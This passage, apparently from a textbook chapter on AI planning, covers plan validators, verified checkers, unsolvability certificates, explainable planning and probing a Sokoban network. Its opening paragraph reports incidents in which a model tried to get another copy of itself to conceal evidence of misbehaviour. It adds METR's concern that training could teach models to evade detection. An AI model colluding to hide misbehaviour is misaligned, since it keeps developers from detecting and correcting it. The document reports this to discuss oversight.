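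Developers face the same problem when they correct the models themselves. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR could become more worried if later models show much less of it, since training might have taught them to avoid detection rather than to behave well. METR adds that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, so an ordinary test before release can't do it.

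## Checking a plan step by step

Execution monitoring checks for errors while a plan is running. A validator checks for them beforehand by simulating the plan on the task description. Most planning competitions have used VAL, the best-known validator, by Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox. A validator can be much simpler than a planner because it only has to follow a given plan, not find one.

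### Following the plan from state to state

For a classical plan, the procedure is short:

1. Set the current state to the initial state.
2. Read the next action. Find its operator, check that the objects have the right number and types, and fill them in.
3. If any precondition is false in the current state, reject the plan.
4. Remove the facts that the action makes false, then add the facts that it makes true.
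5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no actions remain. Accept the plan if every goal condition is now true.

The six-action plan for the three-block task passes:

| Action | State afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 1. unstack(C, A) | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C) |
| 2. put-down(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
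| 3. pick-up(B) | ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C), holding(B) |
| 4. stack(B, C) | on(B, C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
| 5. pick-up(A) | on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(B), holding(A) |
| 6. stack(A, B) | on(A, B), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(A), handempty |

The whole check consists of 14 precondition tests, 27 changes to the list of facts and 2 goal tests. If the program can look up a fact in constant time, the work for a plan $a_1; \dots; a_n$ is proportional to

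$$|s_0| + |G| + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( |\mathrm{pre}(a_i)| + |\mathrm{add}(a_i)| + |\mathrm{del}(a_i)| \big).$$

So the cost grows in step with the length of the plan, even for tasks where finding the plan is extremely hard.

The FF heuristic builds the five-action relaxed plan by ignoring what actions make false. Written as a sequence, the plan is unstack(C, A), pick-up(B), stack(B, C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B). The validator accepts the first action but rejects the plan at the second, because pick-up(B) requires handempty and the hand is still holding C. It can report the failed action and the missing fact.

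Whether a plan is valid always depends on the operators. Debnath and colleagues illustrate their notation with three blocks on the table and an empty hand, and give the single action stack(a, b) as a plan for putting a on b. With the four operators used here, a validator would reject that plan because the hand isn't holding a. The plan is valid only if "stack" also picks up the block.

### Numbers, time and hierarchies

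Numerical quantities complicate even simple tests. In the usual floating-point format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a validator that requires exactly 0.3 litres could reject a correct pouring plan. Allowing a small tolerance fixes this, but a plan that actually misses the target by less than the tolerance will also pass.

Timed plans add two more kinds of test. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, split each action into a start, an end and a condition that must hold in between. In their elevator example, a door takes from time 0 to time 1 to open, and a passenger can only enter while it is open. Entering at 1.25 is fine, but the validator would reject the plan if the passenger started entering at 0.75, because the door wouldn't be open yet.

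The other test concerns things that happen at the same moment. Two simultaneous changes $a$ and $b$ must not interfere, which means that

$$\mathrm{pre}(a) \cap (\mathrm{add}(b) \cup \mathrm{del}(b)) = \emptyset, \qquad \mathrm{add}(a) \cap \mathrm{del}(b) = \emptyset,$$

and the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Suppose the robot tries to unstack C and pick up B at once, as in the first step of the relaxed plan. Both actions have all their preconditions in the initial state. But each makes handempty false while the other requires it, so they interfere.

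Actions that interfere have to happen at different times, and VAL has a setting for the minimum gap between them. If the minimum is 0.01 seconds and the plan leaves only 0.001, VAL rejects a plan that would otherwise be valid. Abdulaziz and Koller's validator accepts any gap above zero and calculates with exact fractions. That makes the definition cleaner, but a plan that depends on a gap of a microsecond is unlikely to work on a real robot.

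A hierarchical plan has to pass the ordinary test and also follow the permitted methods. Suppose the hand picks up B, puts it down, and then carries out the usual six actions. This eight-action plan reaches the goal, but the tower-building method described earlier never produces the first two actions, so a hierarchical validator should reject it. If the planner supplies its breakdown of the task, the validator can check each expansion in turn. If it supplies only the actions, the validator has to find a breakdown that fits them, much as a parser finds the structure of a sentence. Deciding whether such a breakdown exists is NP-complete when methods can leave the order of their subtasks open.

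### Who checks the validator

VAL is a large C++ program, and it has had bugs of its own. The version notes on King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* mention "some significant bug fixes" in one release. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found more:

- VAL can confuse two different facts. If an action requires (P OA OB) and the state contains (P O AOB), VAL treats the precondition as true. (Both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together.) They used this to construct wrong plans that VAL accepts.
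- VAL sometimes rejects a valid plan that includes an action without preconditions.
- VAL crashed on 111 of their competition tasks.

The first bug is the most serious, and the competition tasks had never revealed it. Passing tests on standard examples is therefore weak evidence that a validator is correct.

Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their own validator in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing definitions and machine-checked proofs. They started from a mathematical definition of a valid plan. In simplified form, with $[\,]$ for the empty plan and $a;\pi$ for action $a$ followed by the rest of the plan $\pi$, it is

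$$\mathrm{ok}(s, [\,]) \iff G \subseteq s, \qquad \mathrm{ok}(s, a;\pi) \iff \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s \,\text{ and }\, \mathrm{ok}(\gamma(s,a), \pi).$$

They then wrote an efficient program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan meets the definition. To decide whether to trust the validator, a reader can study the 50-line definition and rely on the proof for the optimised code. The corresponding part of VAL takes 224 lines.

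The proof costs surprisingly little speed. The table gives the slowest check in four domains, in seconds, with another unverified validator, INVAL, for comparison.

| Domain | VAL | INVAL | Verified validator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistics | 0.048 | 0.360 | 0.024 |
| Openstacks | 0.188 | 1.832 | 0.344 |
| VisitAll | 0.528 | 50.992 | 1.304 |
| NoMystery | 0.628 | 49.916 | 4.992 |

VAL accepted only 37 of the 50 NoMystery plans, apparently because it crashed on the others, so its time there may be too low. The verified validator for timed plans was always slower than VAL but never took more than a second, and both gave the same result on every plan in the test.

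Users of both verified validators still have to trust Isabelle and the unproved code that reads the PDDL files. The definition could also be wrong, so Abdulaziz and Lammich proved some properties that should follow from it, for example that a plan with correctly typed actions never produces a badly formed state.

### Proving that no plan exists

A validator checks a plan by simulating it, so it cannot check a planner's report that a task has no plan. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) used a verified program as a reference and found that a leading planner sometimes incorrectly reported that no plan of a certain length existed.

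Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert proposed in 2017 that planners should back up such claims with a *certificate*, a proof that an independent program can check. The simplest kind, as Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, explains, is a set of states $S$ with three properties:

$$s_0 \in S, \qquad S \cap S_g = \emptyset, \qquad \gamma(s,a) \in S \;\text{ for all } s \in S \text{ and every action } a \text{ applicable in } s.$$

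The agent starts inside the set, no action leads out of it, and it contains no goal state. So no plan can exist.

Suppose the goal is an impossible circular tower, with A on B, B on C and C on A. The 22 reachable states of the three-block task form a certificate that no plan exists. The checker confirms that the initial state is among them, that none meets all three goal conditions, and that each of the 42 possible steps leads to another state in the set. This check doesn't depend on how the planner found the states.

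With ten blocks there are too many states to list, so practical certificates describe the set with logical formulas. The formula "at least one of the three goal conditions is false" covers the initial state and excludes every goal state, but it fails the last test because it also covers an impossible state in which A is on B, B is on C and the hand is holding C. Stacking C on A from there would make all three goal conditions true. The planner has to add conditions, such as that nothing lies on a block the hand is holding.

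A later version of the method lets a planner build its proof in stages. The planner collects *dead* states, which no plan passes through, until it can show that the initial state or every goal state is dead. One proof can therefore combine findings from several heuristics. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), Wang and Abdulaziz extended certification to timed tasks by translating them into a form that an existing verified checker accepts. But existing planning algorithms can't produce such certificates.

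Programs that check certificates can have bugs too. While working on a verified checker, Nicodemus found a critical bug in Helve, a C++ program that checks the staged proofs. One line used the wrong variable, so Helve compared a set of actions with itself and accepted every claim that one set of actions was contained in another. Someone could therefore use the false claim that the empty set contains all actions to "prove" that no action can ever lead out of the initial state. Helve rejected the simplest such proof for another reason, but it would have accepted versions adapted to particular tasks.

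The verified checker isn't finished. In addition, all the existing certificate checkers for these methods rely on Fast Downward to translate the PDDL files into a list of actions, and they don't check that translation. If it is wrong, the checker verifies a correct proof about the wrong task.

### Proving that no plan is shorter

To prove that a plan is the cheapest possible, a certificate has to rule out every plan below its cost. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, do this with a condition $\varphi(s, c)$ on a state $s$ and a cost $c$ spent reaching it. For a plan of cost $B$, the certificate proves three statements:

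- **Start:** $\varphi(s_0, 0)$ is true.
- **Step:** if $\varphi(s, c)$ is true and an action of cost $k$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ with $c + k < B$, then $\varphi(s', c + k)$ is true.
- **Goal:** $\varphi(s, c)$ is false for every goal state $s$ and every $c < B$.

In the three-block task, every action has cost 1 and $B$ is 6. Let $\varphi(s, c)$ mean that $c$ is at least $d(s)$, the smallest number of actions that leads from the initial state to $s$. $\varphi$ holds at the start because $d(s_0) = 0$. It still holds after each action, because an action adds 1 to the cost and increases $d$ by at most 1. The finished tower has $d = 6$, so no plan can reach it with a cost below $B$.

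A planner doesn't have to work out $d$ for every state. A* (best-first search with $W = 1$ and an admissible heuristic) leaves many states unexpanded because their cost so far plus the heuristic's estimate already reaches $B$. The certificate lists the expanded states with their costs, and the heuristic supplies a proof for the rest. Since $B$ is unknown until A* finds a plan, A* writes the proof with placeholders and fills them in at the end. VAL then confirms that the plan works and has the stated cost, and a second program checks the certificate.

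Dold and colleagues argue that keeping this record slows A* by no more than a constant factor for the two kinds of heuristic they studied, one of which is h_max. They give no measurements, and in January 2026 Nicodemus knew of no implementation. The constant could be 2 or 50, so it isn't clear yet whether the slowdown is small enough for routine use. Solvers for logical formulas already do something similar, and their competitions require proofs when a solver reports that a formula has no solution.

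### What a valid plan can still get wrong

Even a perfect validator shows only that a plan fits the files. The six-action plan can pass every test above and still fail in at least three ways:

| What is wrong | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The model doesn't match the world | C is a pyramid, so B slides off when the hand stacks it there |
| The goal isn't what the person wanted | The person wanted A at the bottom and C at the top, but the file asks for A on B and B on C |
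| The model leaves out a side effect | The hand puts C down on someone's glasses, because the model doesn't record where on the table a block lands |

A certificate doesn't help with any of these. It could prove that no shorter plan builds the upside-down tower.

The PDDL files can rule out side effects that their author has anticipated. An ordinary goal covers only the final state, so a plan that switches a smoke alarm off and back on before the end would pass. PDDL3, which VAL supports, allows conditions that must hold throughout the plan, such as the alarm staying on. VAL would then reject the plan at the step that switches the alarm off. The glasses are harder to protect because the model doesn't include them or the positions of the blocks.

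### Reviewing PDDL that a language model wrote

The planning model is more likely to be wrong when a language model writes the files. Mangannavar and colleagues mention invented predicates, wrongly encoded constraints, mismatched types and missing initial facts as typical mistakes. A validator catches some of these, such as an undeclared predicate, but a person has to look for the rest and can use the validator to help.

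A reviewer can start with the initial state, drawing the scene from the listed facts alone and comparing it with the real one. An extra clear(A) is easy to spot when the drawing shows C on top of A. Missing facts need a separate check because the planner treats them as false.

The reviewer can then check which facts each operator should make false. Testing a plan that ought to fail can reveal omissions. If the language model had left out everything that unstack makes false, the five-action relaxed plan would pass, with C both on A and in the hand. The reviewer should also test plans that ought to work, because an unnecessary precondition can make a simple task impossible.

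Known-good plans can also be used in bulk. Debnath and colleagues independently rebuilt the actions of seven domains and ran 1,006 saved plans through them without a failure. This is good evidence that the new actions allow every step in those plans, but not that they rule out invalid steps, because an operator with a missing precondition would pass the same test.

For a small task, a program can list every reachable state. A correct model of three blocks has 22 states, but the faulty pick-up operator that lets a block stand on itself produces more. The reviewer can look through the extra states to find the mistake.

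Finally, someone who knows what the user wants should look at a picture of the finished state, which would reveal the upside-down tower. If a program has repaired the files, the reviewer also needs to compare the last version with the first. For example, one repair routine in Mangannavar and colleagues' system trims the initial state to make the search smaller, and it could remove a fact that mattered.

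## Asking a planner why it chose an action

A reviewer who has checked the plan and the files may still wonder why the hand starts by putting C on the table. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out in *Explainable Planning* that "Why did you do that?" can mean two things. In a long plan, the user may not see which later action depends on this one. In a short plan, the user more often has an alternative in mind and wants to know what is wrong with it.

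### What an action is for

A program can find an action's purpose by following the plan's causal links from the action to the goal. In the six-action plan, putting C down has two causal links to later actions. It empties the hand, which must be empty to pick up B, and it makes C clear, which stacking B on C requires. Stacking B on C achieves a goal condition.

These links depend only on the plan and the operators, so the answer is the same whether breadth-first search or a language model produced the plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) mentions a 2014 system that used such answers to help people assemble a home theatre. The paper classes these answers as contrastive, but explaining why an action is included is closer to stating its purpose.

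Links are most useful when an action's benefit comes much later. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the evening's peak supply within thermal limits. Explaining why the planner acted so early also requires considering the alternative of waiting until evening, when demand was too high for the network to be reconfigured.

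An action is redundant if no chain of links connects it to the goal. If there were a fourth block on the table and the plan ended by picking it up, nothing would depend on that action. However, a chain to the goal doesn't prove that an action is necessary. STRIPS's ten-action plan picks up A, stacks it on B, takes it off again and puts it down. Putting A down empties the hand for picking up B, so all four actions of this detour have a chain to the goal.

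Removing actions is a better test. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) describes a method by Fink and Yang that removes an action and every later action that depends on it, then checks whether the remaining actions still reach the goal. Removing the first "pick up A" from the ten-action plan also removes the other three actions of the detour, which leaves the shortest plan.

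This method doesn't always find every redundant group, and deciding whether a plan contains one is hard in general. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of test questions about planning, therefore covers only single actions and consecutive pairs, which a program can check in polynomial time. Removing any single action breaks the ten-action plan, but removing pairs of actions that undo each other, as described earlier, eliminates the whole detour.

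### Why this action and not another

Fox and colleagues reject "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer because it states the obvious. Giving a heuristic value doesn't help much, since it means little to most users. Fox and colleagues propose showing what would happen if the planner followed the user's suggestion.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turned this into a working system:

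1. The user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another.
2. The program turns the alternative into a constraint $\phi$ and adds it to the task $\Pi$, giving a restricted task $\Pi \times \phi$.
3. The original planner solves the restricted task.
4. VAL checks the new plan against the original task, and the program shows both plans with their differences and costs.

The user can then ask about the new plan or add another constraint. The planner needs no changes because the constraints are ordinary PDDL. For example, to force an action into the plan, the program gives that action an extra effect, "done", and adds "done" to the goal.

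Suppose the user asks why the hand puts C on the table before stacking B on C, and not afterwards. The program can make "done" an effect of stack(B, C) and a precondition of put-down(C). The shortest plan now has ten actions:

| Step | Original plan | B onto C first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unstack C from A | pick up B |
| 2 | put down C | stack B on C |
| 3 | pick up B | unstack B from C |
| 4 | stack B on C | put down B |
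| 5 | pick up A | unstack C from A |
| 6 | stack A on B | put down C |
| 7 | | pick up B |
| 8 | | stack B on C |
| 9 | | pick up A |
| 10 | | stack A on B |

The first four actions of the new plan lead back to the initial state, and the other six are the original plan. The user's suggestion therefore adds four actions and achieves nothing, because the hand can't move C while B is on top of it.

Fox and colleagues foresaw that a planner might undo the user's suggestion, and they consider forbidding it from returning to the state where the user intervened. In this example, that would leave no plan, because once the hand has taken B off C again, it can only put B back on C or restore the initial state by putting B on the table. The user would learn that the suggestion doesn't work, but not that it is only a four-action detour.

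Krarup and colleagues had a similar problem with a warehouse task in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver pallets. The original plan takes about 20 minutes. When they asked why Tom didn't set up a certain shelf, the planner returned a 23-minute plan in which Tom sets up the shelf but neither robot uses it. They then required a causal chain from that action to a goal, and the planner returned a 29-minute plan. In this plan, Tom unloads a pallet onto the shelf and picks it up again, so setting up the shelf is linked to the goal but still pointless, as in the STRIPS plan.

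To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive. In the largest group, 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan at all. The researchers took them to be asking why the action was used "rather than not being used", but some participants may have wanted to know what the action was for. The study shows that people mostly ask about particular actions, but it is weaker evidence that they nearly always have an alternative in mind.

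### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A plan can surprise a user who is wrong about the task. Someone who thinks all three blocks start on the table will expect a four-action plan and wonder why this one has six.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a correction to the user's model. Let $M$ be that model and $\pi$ the planner's plan. The program looks for the smallest set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ that makes $\pi$ a cheapest plan in the corrected model $M_{\mathcal{E}}$:

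$$\min |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi, M_{\mathcal{E}}) = C^*(M_{\mathcal{E}}).$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the plan, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work, and $C^*$ is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Each correction has to bring the user's model closer to the planner's.

In the example, two corrections are enough: C is on A, and A is not clear. With only the first correction, the user's model would still allow the four-action plan. The program doesn't need to correct the user's belief that C is on the table, because it doesn't make any shorter plan possible. A person who hears that C is on A would work out the rest, so the number of corrections is only a rough measure of how much the user needs to hear.

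Chakraborti and colleagues describe a Fetch robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A user who doesn't know any of this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and doesn't see why it tucks in its arm. The shortest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm.

This explanation can stop working if the user learns more. If the user hears that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because the user hasn't been told that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. Adding that fact to the explanation solves the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it, but such explanations are longer.

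The method assumes that the planner has a copy of the user's model and that the user can work out the optimal plan in it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, because users would have to describe everything they believe. It builds on earlier work in which the robot infers those beliefs through a dialogue. Several sets of corrections can also tie for smallest, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some of these sets more than others.

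A more serious risk is that the planner's model, not the user's, is wrong. If a language model added clear(A) to the files by mistake, the program would try to correct a user who rightly believes that A is covered. Chakraborti and colleagues do let the user dispute an explanation and have the robot's model changed instead.

### Why there is no plan

If the user's alternative makes the task impossible, replanning produces no plan to compare with the original. In the warehouse, a user might ask why Tom sets up a shelf instead of loading a pallet. If Tom loads the pallet, both robots will be carrying one. A robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet, and it can only unload onto a shelf that is ready, so neither robot can ever unload.

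This argument is short because the dead end comes immediately. A planner usually has to rule out a huge number of states, and a certificate that does so is meant for a program to check rather than for a person to read. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) instead explain why no plan exists through conflicts between goals. A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals that the user can give up so that a plan exists for the rest, where restoring any of those goals would make the problem unsolvable again.

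For the circular tower, the three conditions form a single conflict, and dropping any one of them resolves it. This explanation is much easier to understand than a list of 22 states. It doesn't prove that the conditions conflict, but a separate certificate could. Larger tasks can have too many conflicts to show at once. One task with 19 goals had 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets.

The user can see from a conflict which goals clash, but not why. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) look for the reason in simplified versions of the task, which give shorter explanations than certificates do.

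#### Scheduling the Perseverance rover

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool NASA built to explain such failures to the people who plan the Perseverance rover's work on Mars. The rover's scheduler places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one it has placed. If an activity doesn't fit, the planners need to know which constraint to relax.

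Crosscheck first finds the point at which the activity stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with only some of the higher-priority activities, checks whether the failed activity now fits, and keeps halving the range. Searching 32 activities takes about five runs.

Crosscheck then works out when each constraint would allow the activity and looks for the smallest groups of constraints that have no time in common. Suppose a half-hour activity has to take place between 10:00 and 14:00, after a drive that ends at 12:00. It also needs the robot arm, which is free from 10:00 to 11:00 and from 15:00 to 17:00. Any two of these constraints leave enough time for the activity, but all three together don't. Crosscheck would report the three as a group, and the planners could move the drive or extend the window. In the worst case, the number of groups it has to check doubles with every added constraint.

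Agrawal and colleagues wrote their paper before the rover landed, when Crosscheck was the planned tool for operations, so the paper can't show how well Crosscheck worked during the mission.

### Comparing the answer with the search

Crosscheck's answer describes what the scheduler did, because it reruns the same simple procedure and finds the step that caused the failure. The contrastive method instead runs a new search on a different task. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly answer questions about the planning process.

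In the greedy search on the three-block task, for example, the planner first tried stacking B on C, then turned back without calculating that such a plan takes ten actions. The fact that the chosen plan takes six actions instead of ten is therefore a good reason to accept it, but doesn't explain why the planner chose it.

Only the search log contains that reason, but the log can be too long for anyone to read in full. With ten blocks, a breadth-first planner may have to generate tens of millions of states. A program could pick out the entries for the two states the user is asking about.

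Someone deciding whether to use a plan needs the comparison, while an engineer fixing a bad heuristic or an auditor checking whether the planner followed its own rules needs the log. Users' questions can also change as they gain experience. Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers introduced a planner to automate drilling, users first asked about the model as a whole, then asked more about individual actions and alternatives once they trusted it.

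This comparison is fair because six and ten are the shortest possible plan lengths. If a planner doesn't guarantee shortest plans, the user's alternative may look worse only because the planner found a longer plan for it than necessary.

Krarup and colleagues tested this on 12 competition problems with 840 randomly generated questions. For each problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the planning time. But the planner found no plan for 86 of the questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. The user can't tell from such a failure whether the suggestion is impossible or just hard to plan for. On the harder problems, many of the questions led to better plans than the original, so the correct explanation for the original choice is that the planner missed a better plan.

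### Whether explanations help users

In a second study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to use their system to understand the warehouse plan. All of them could ask questions and see the resulting plans. For ten of them, the system also highlighted the differences and costs.

| | With highlighting | Without highlighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
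| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Median satisfaction (out of 5) | 4 | 3 |

The reported p-value for the difference in satisfaction is about one in ten million. That is far too small given 20 participants and the reported test statistic, so the analysis probably treated each person's several ratings as independent. The difference may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. The study also didn't measure whether people understood the plan, and it had no group without explanations. Some participants wanted more than a comparison. One asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", which causal links might have provided.

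Fouilhé and colleagues ran a larger study with a more objective measure. They put a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, between the user and the planner. The model translates the user's question into one of a fixed set of formal questions. A conventional program then computes the conflicts or corrections, and the model puts the result into ordinary language. The model can also suggest questions and answer follow-ups.

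The 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. They chose among 19 conflicting goals, each worth points, and tried to get the highest total. One group used the language model, while the other chose from a list of questions and received answers from fixed templates.

| | Language model | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
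| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but participants with the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked fewer questions but got more information from each, because the model often turned one question into several formal ones. In that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. The conversations may have helped, or more motivated people may have both asked more and planned better.

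So the language model made the system more pleasant to use without clearly improving the plans. It can also introduce errors when it translates a user's question and when it words the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the translated questions and found 91 correct. In most of the other cases, the model asked for an unnecessary clarification or answered without running the program that computes conflicts. The researchers didn't measure whether the model worded the answers correctly. An interface could show the computed list of conflicting goals beside the model's sentence so that users could compare the two. This requires a separate program to compute the conflicts, so it wouldn't work for a language model that explains its own plan.

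## Inspecting planners that are neural networks

A language model's explanation of its plan comes from the same network as the plan, so an auditor has no independent record to check it against. GPS had a table of connections and a tree of goals, STRIPS had a stack, and a best-first planner can log every state it expands. A neural network has none of these. It passes lists of numbers, called *activations*, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple function to get the inputs for the next layer.

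The weights determine which action follows from which situation, as the table and the ranking of differences did in GPS. People wrote those, but training produced the weights by adjusting them in small steps to improve the output. Nothing in that process requires any particular weight or activation to stand for clear(A) or for a subgoal. Anyone who has the network can record all of its arithmetic, but the record is too large to be useful. For Qwen 2.5-72B, it would include roughly 72 billion multiplications per token.

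An auditor can instead look for the plan in the network's activations. If the network is a language model, the auditor can also read the reasoning it writes before its answer. This text is far easier to read than the activations, but it may omit or misstate what happened in them.

### Probes and interventions

Suppose a neural network controls the robot hand, and an auditor wants to find out whether the network has settled on moving C first before the hand starts to move. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts such a fact from the activations. The auditor runs the network on many block tasks, records the activations $g$ at the start of each, and notes which block the hand moved first. Training a linear probe on these examples gives a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. The probe computes the scores

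$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and predicts the answer with the highest score.

If the probe does well on new tasks, the activations contain the information it needs. But they also contain a description of the blocks, and the probe might be computing the answer from that. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the network's raw input. If the second probe does much worse, the network has probably computed the answer itself.

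Even then, the network may not use what the probe finds. For example, two activations might both be 1 when the hand will move C first and −1 when it will move B first, while only one of them affects the output. A probe that reads the other will always predict the first move correctly, even though changing that activation would not change the output.

An *intervention* tests for this by changing the activations during a run. With a linear probe, the researcher can add the weights for a different answer:

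$$g' = g + w_k.$$

If adding the weights for "B first" makes the hand pick up B, the network uses this information to choose its action. If nothing happens, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use to choose its action, or the change may have been too small.

### Finding a plan in a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. It was *model-free*, meaning that nobody gave it a transition function $\gamma$ or built one into its design. Networks of this type play Sokoban well and improve when they get extra time before the first move. This suggests planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

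The network has three layers, and it runs all three of them three times before each move. In every layer, each square of the 8 × 8 board has its own 32 activations. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

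Each fact has five possible values, four directions and "never", so a probe for one square needs only 160 weights.

The probes predicted both facts far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network stores its information about a square at that square's own position. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some routes had gaps.

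The arrows also show how a plan develops. They spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, on several routes at once. In some levels, they first traced an obvious route, which was then replaced by a longer one that worked. These observations come from selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the improvement. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later moves more accurately.

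For the interventions, they designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

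| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the decoded plan influences what the agent does. In the examples shown, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route. The random weights worked surprisingly often, but their success varied enormously from one set to another. The 200 levels for each kind of route were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they don't amount to 200 independent tests.

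The probes and interventions don't explain how the network calculates its plan. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a search from both ends, but they base this on how the arrows spread.

### How the network extends and abandons a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the calculation in the weights of another network with the same design, trained for 2 billion steps. The network's activations form 96 *channels*, each with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found that many represent the plan directly. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. They called 59 of the 96 channels *path channels*.

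To test this, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recalculate it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

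They also tried to change the agent's next move by altering its activations. Altering the channels for box movements worked in 86.3% of cases and altering those for agent movements in 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% using earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, like the useless activation in the example above. Altering the agent channels worked less often partly because they have no effect while the agent is pushing a box.

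The network builds a path as follows:

1. The weights that read the board raise the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights copy a high value to the next square. In a channel for moving right, one pattern extends the path to the right, starting from a box, and another extends it to the left, starting from a target.
3. Weaker weights copy values between channels for different directions, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
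4. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along the path by the same weights and erase it. A different direction can then take over.
5. If several directions compete on a square, each lowers the others until the strongest one wins.

The weights in step 2 encode where the box ends up after a push, which is part of what $\gamma$ specifies. The negative values act partly as preconditions, because they stop the network from planning moves through walls. The network learned both without being trained to predict the next state.

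Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fourth step by making the negative values at certain walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the change kept a path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for moves far ahead, but in only 48.9% of cases in the channels for moves coming up soon. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes.

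#### A wrong reason for choosing the shorter route

The network usually pushes a box along the shortest route, which training encouraged by slightly penalizing every step. The weights suggest that the network takes whichever route connects first, without comparing lengths. The shorter route normally connects first because paths grow by only a few squares at a time.

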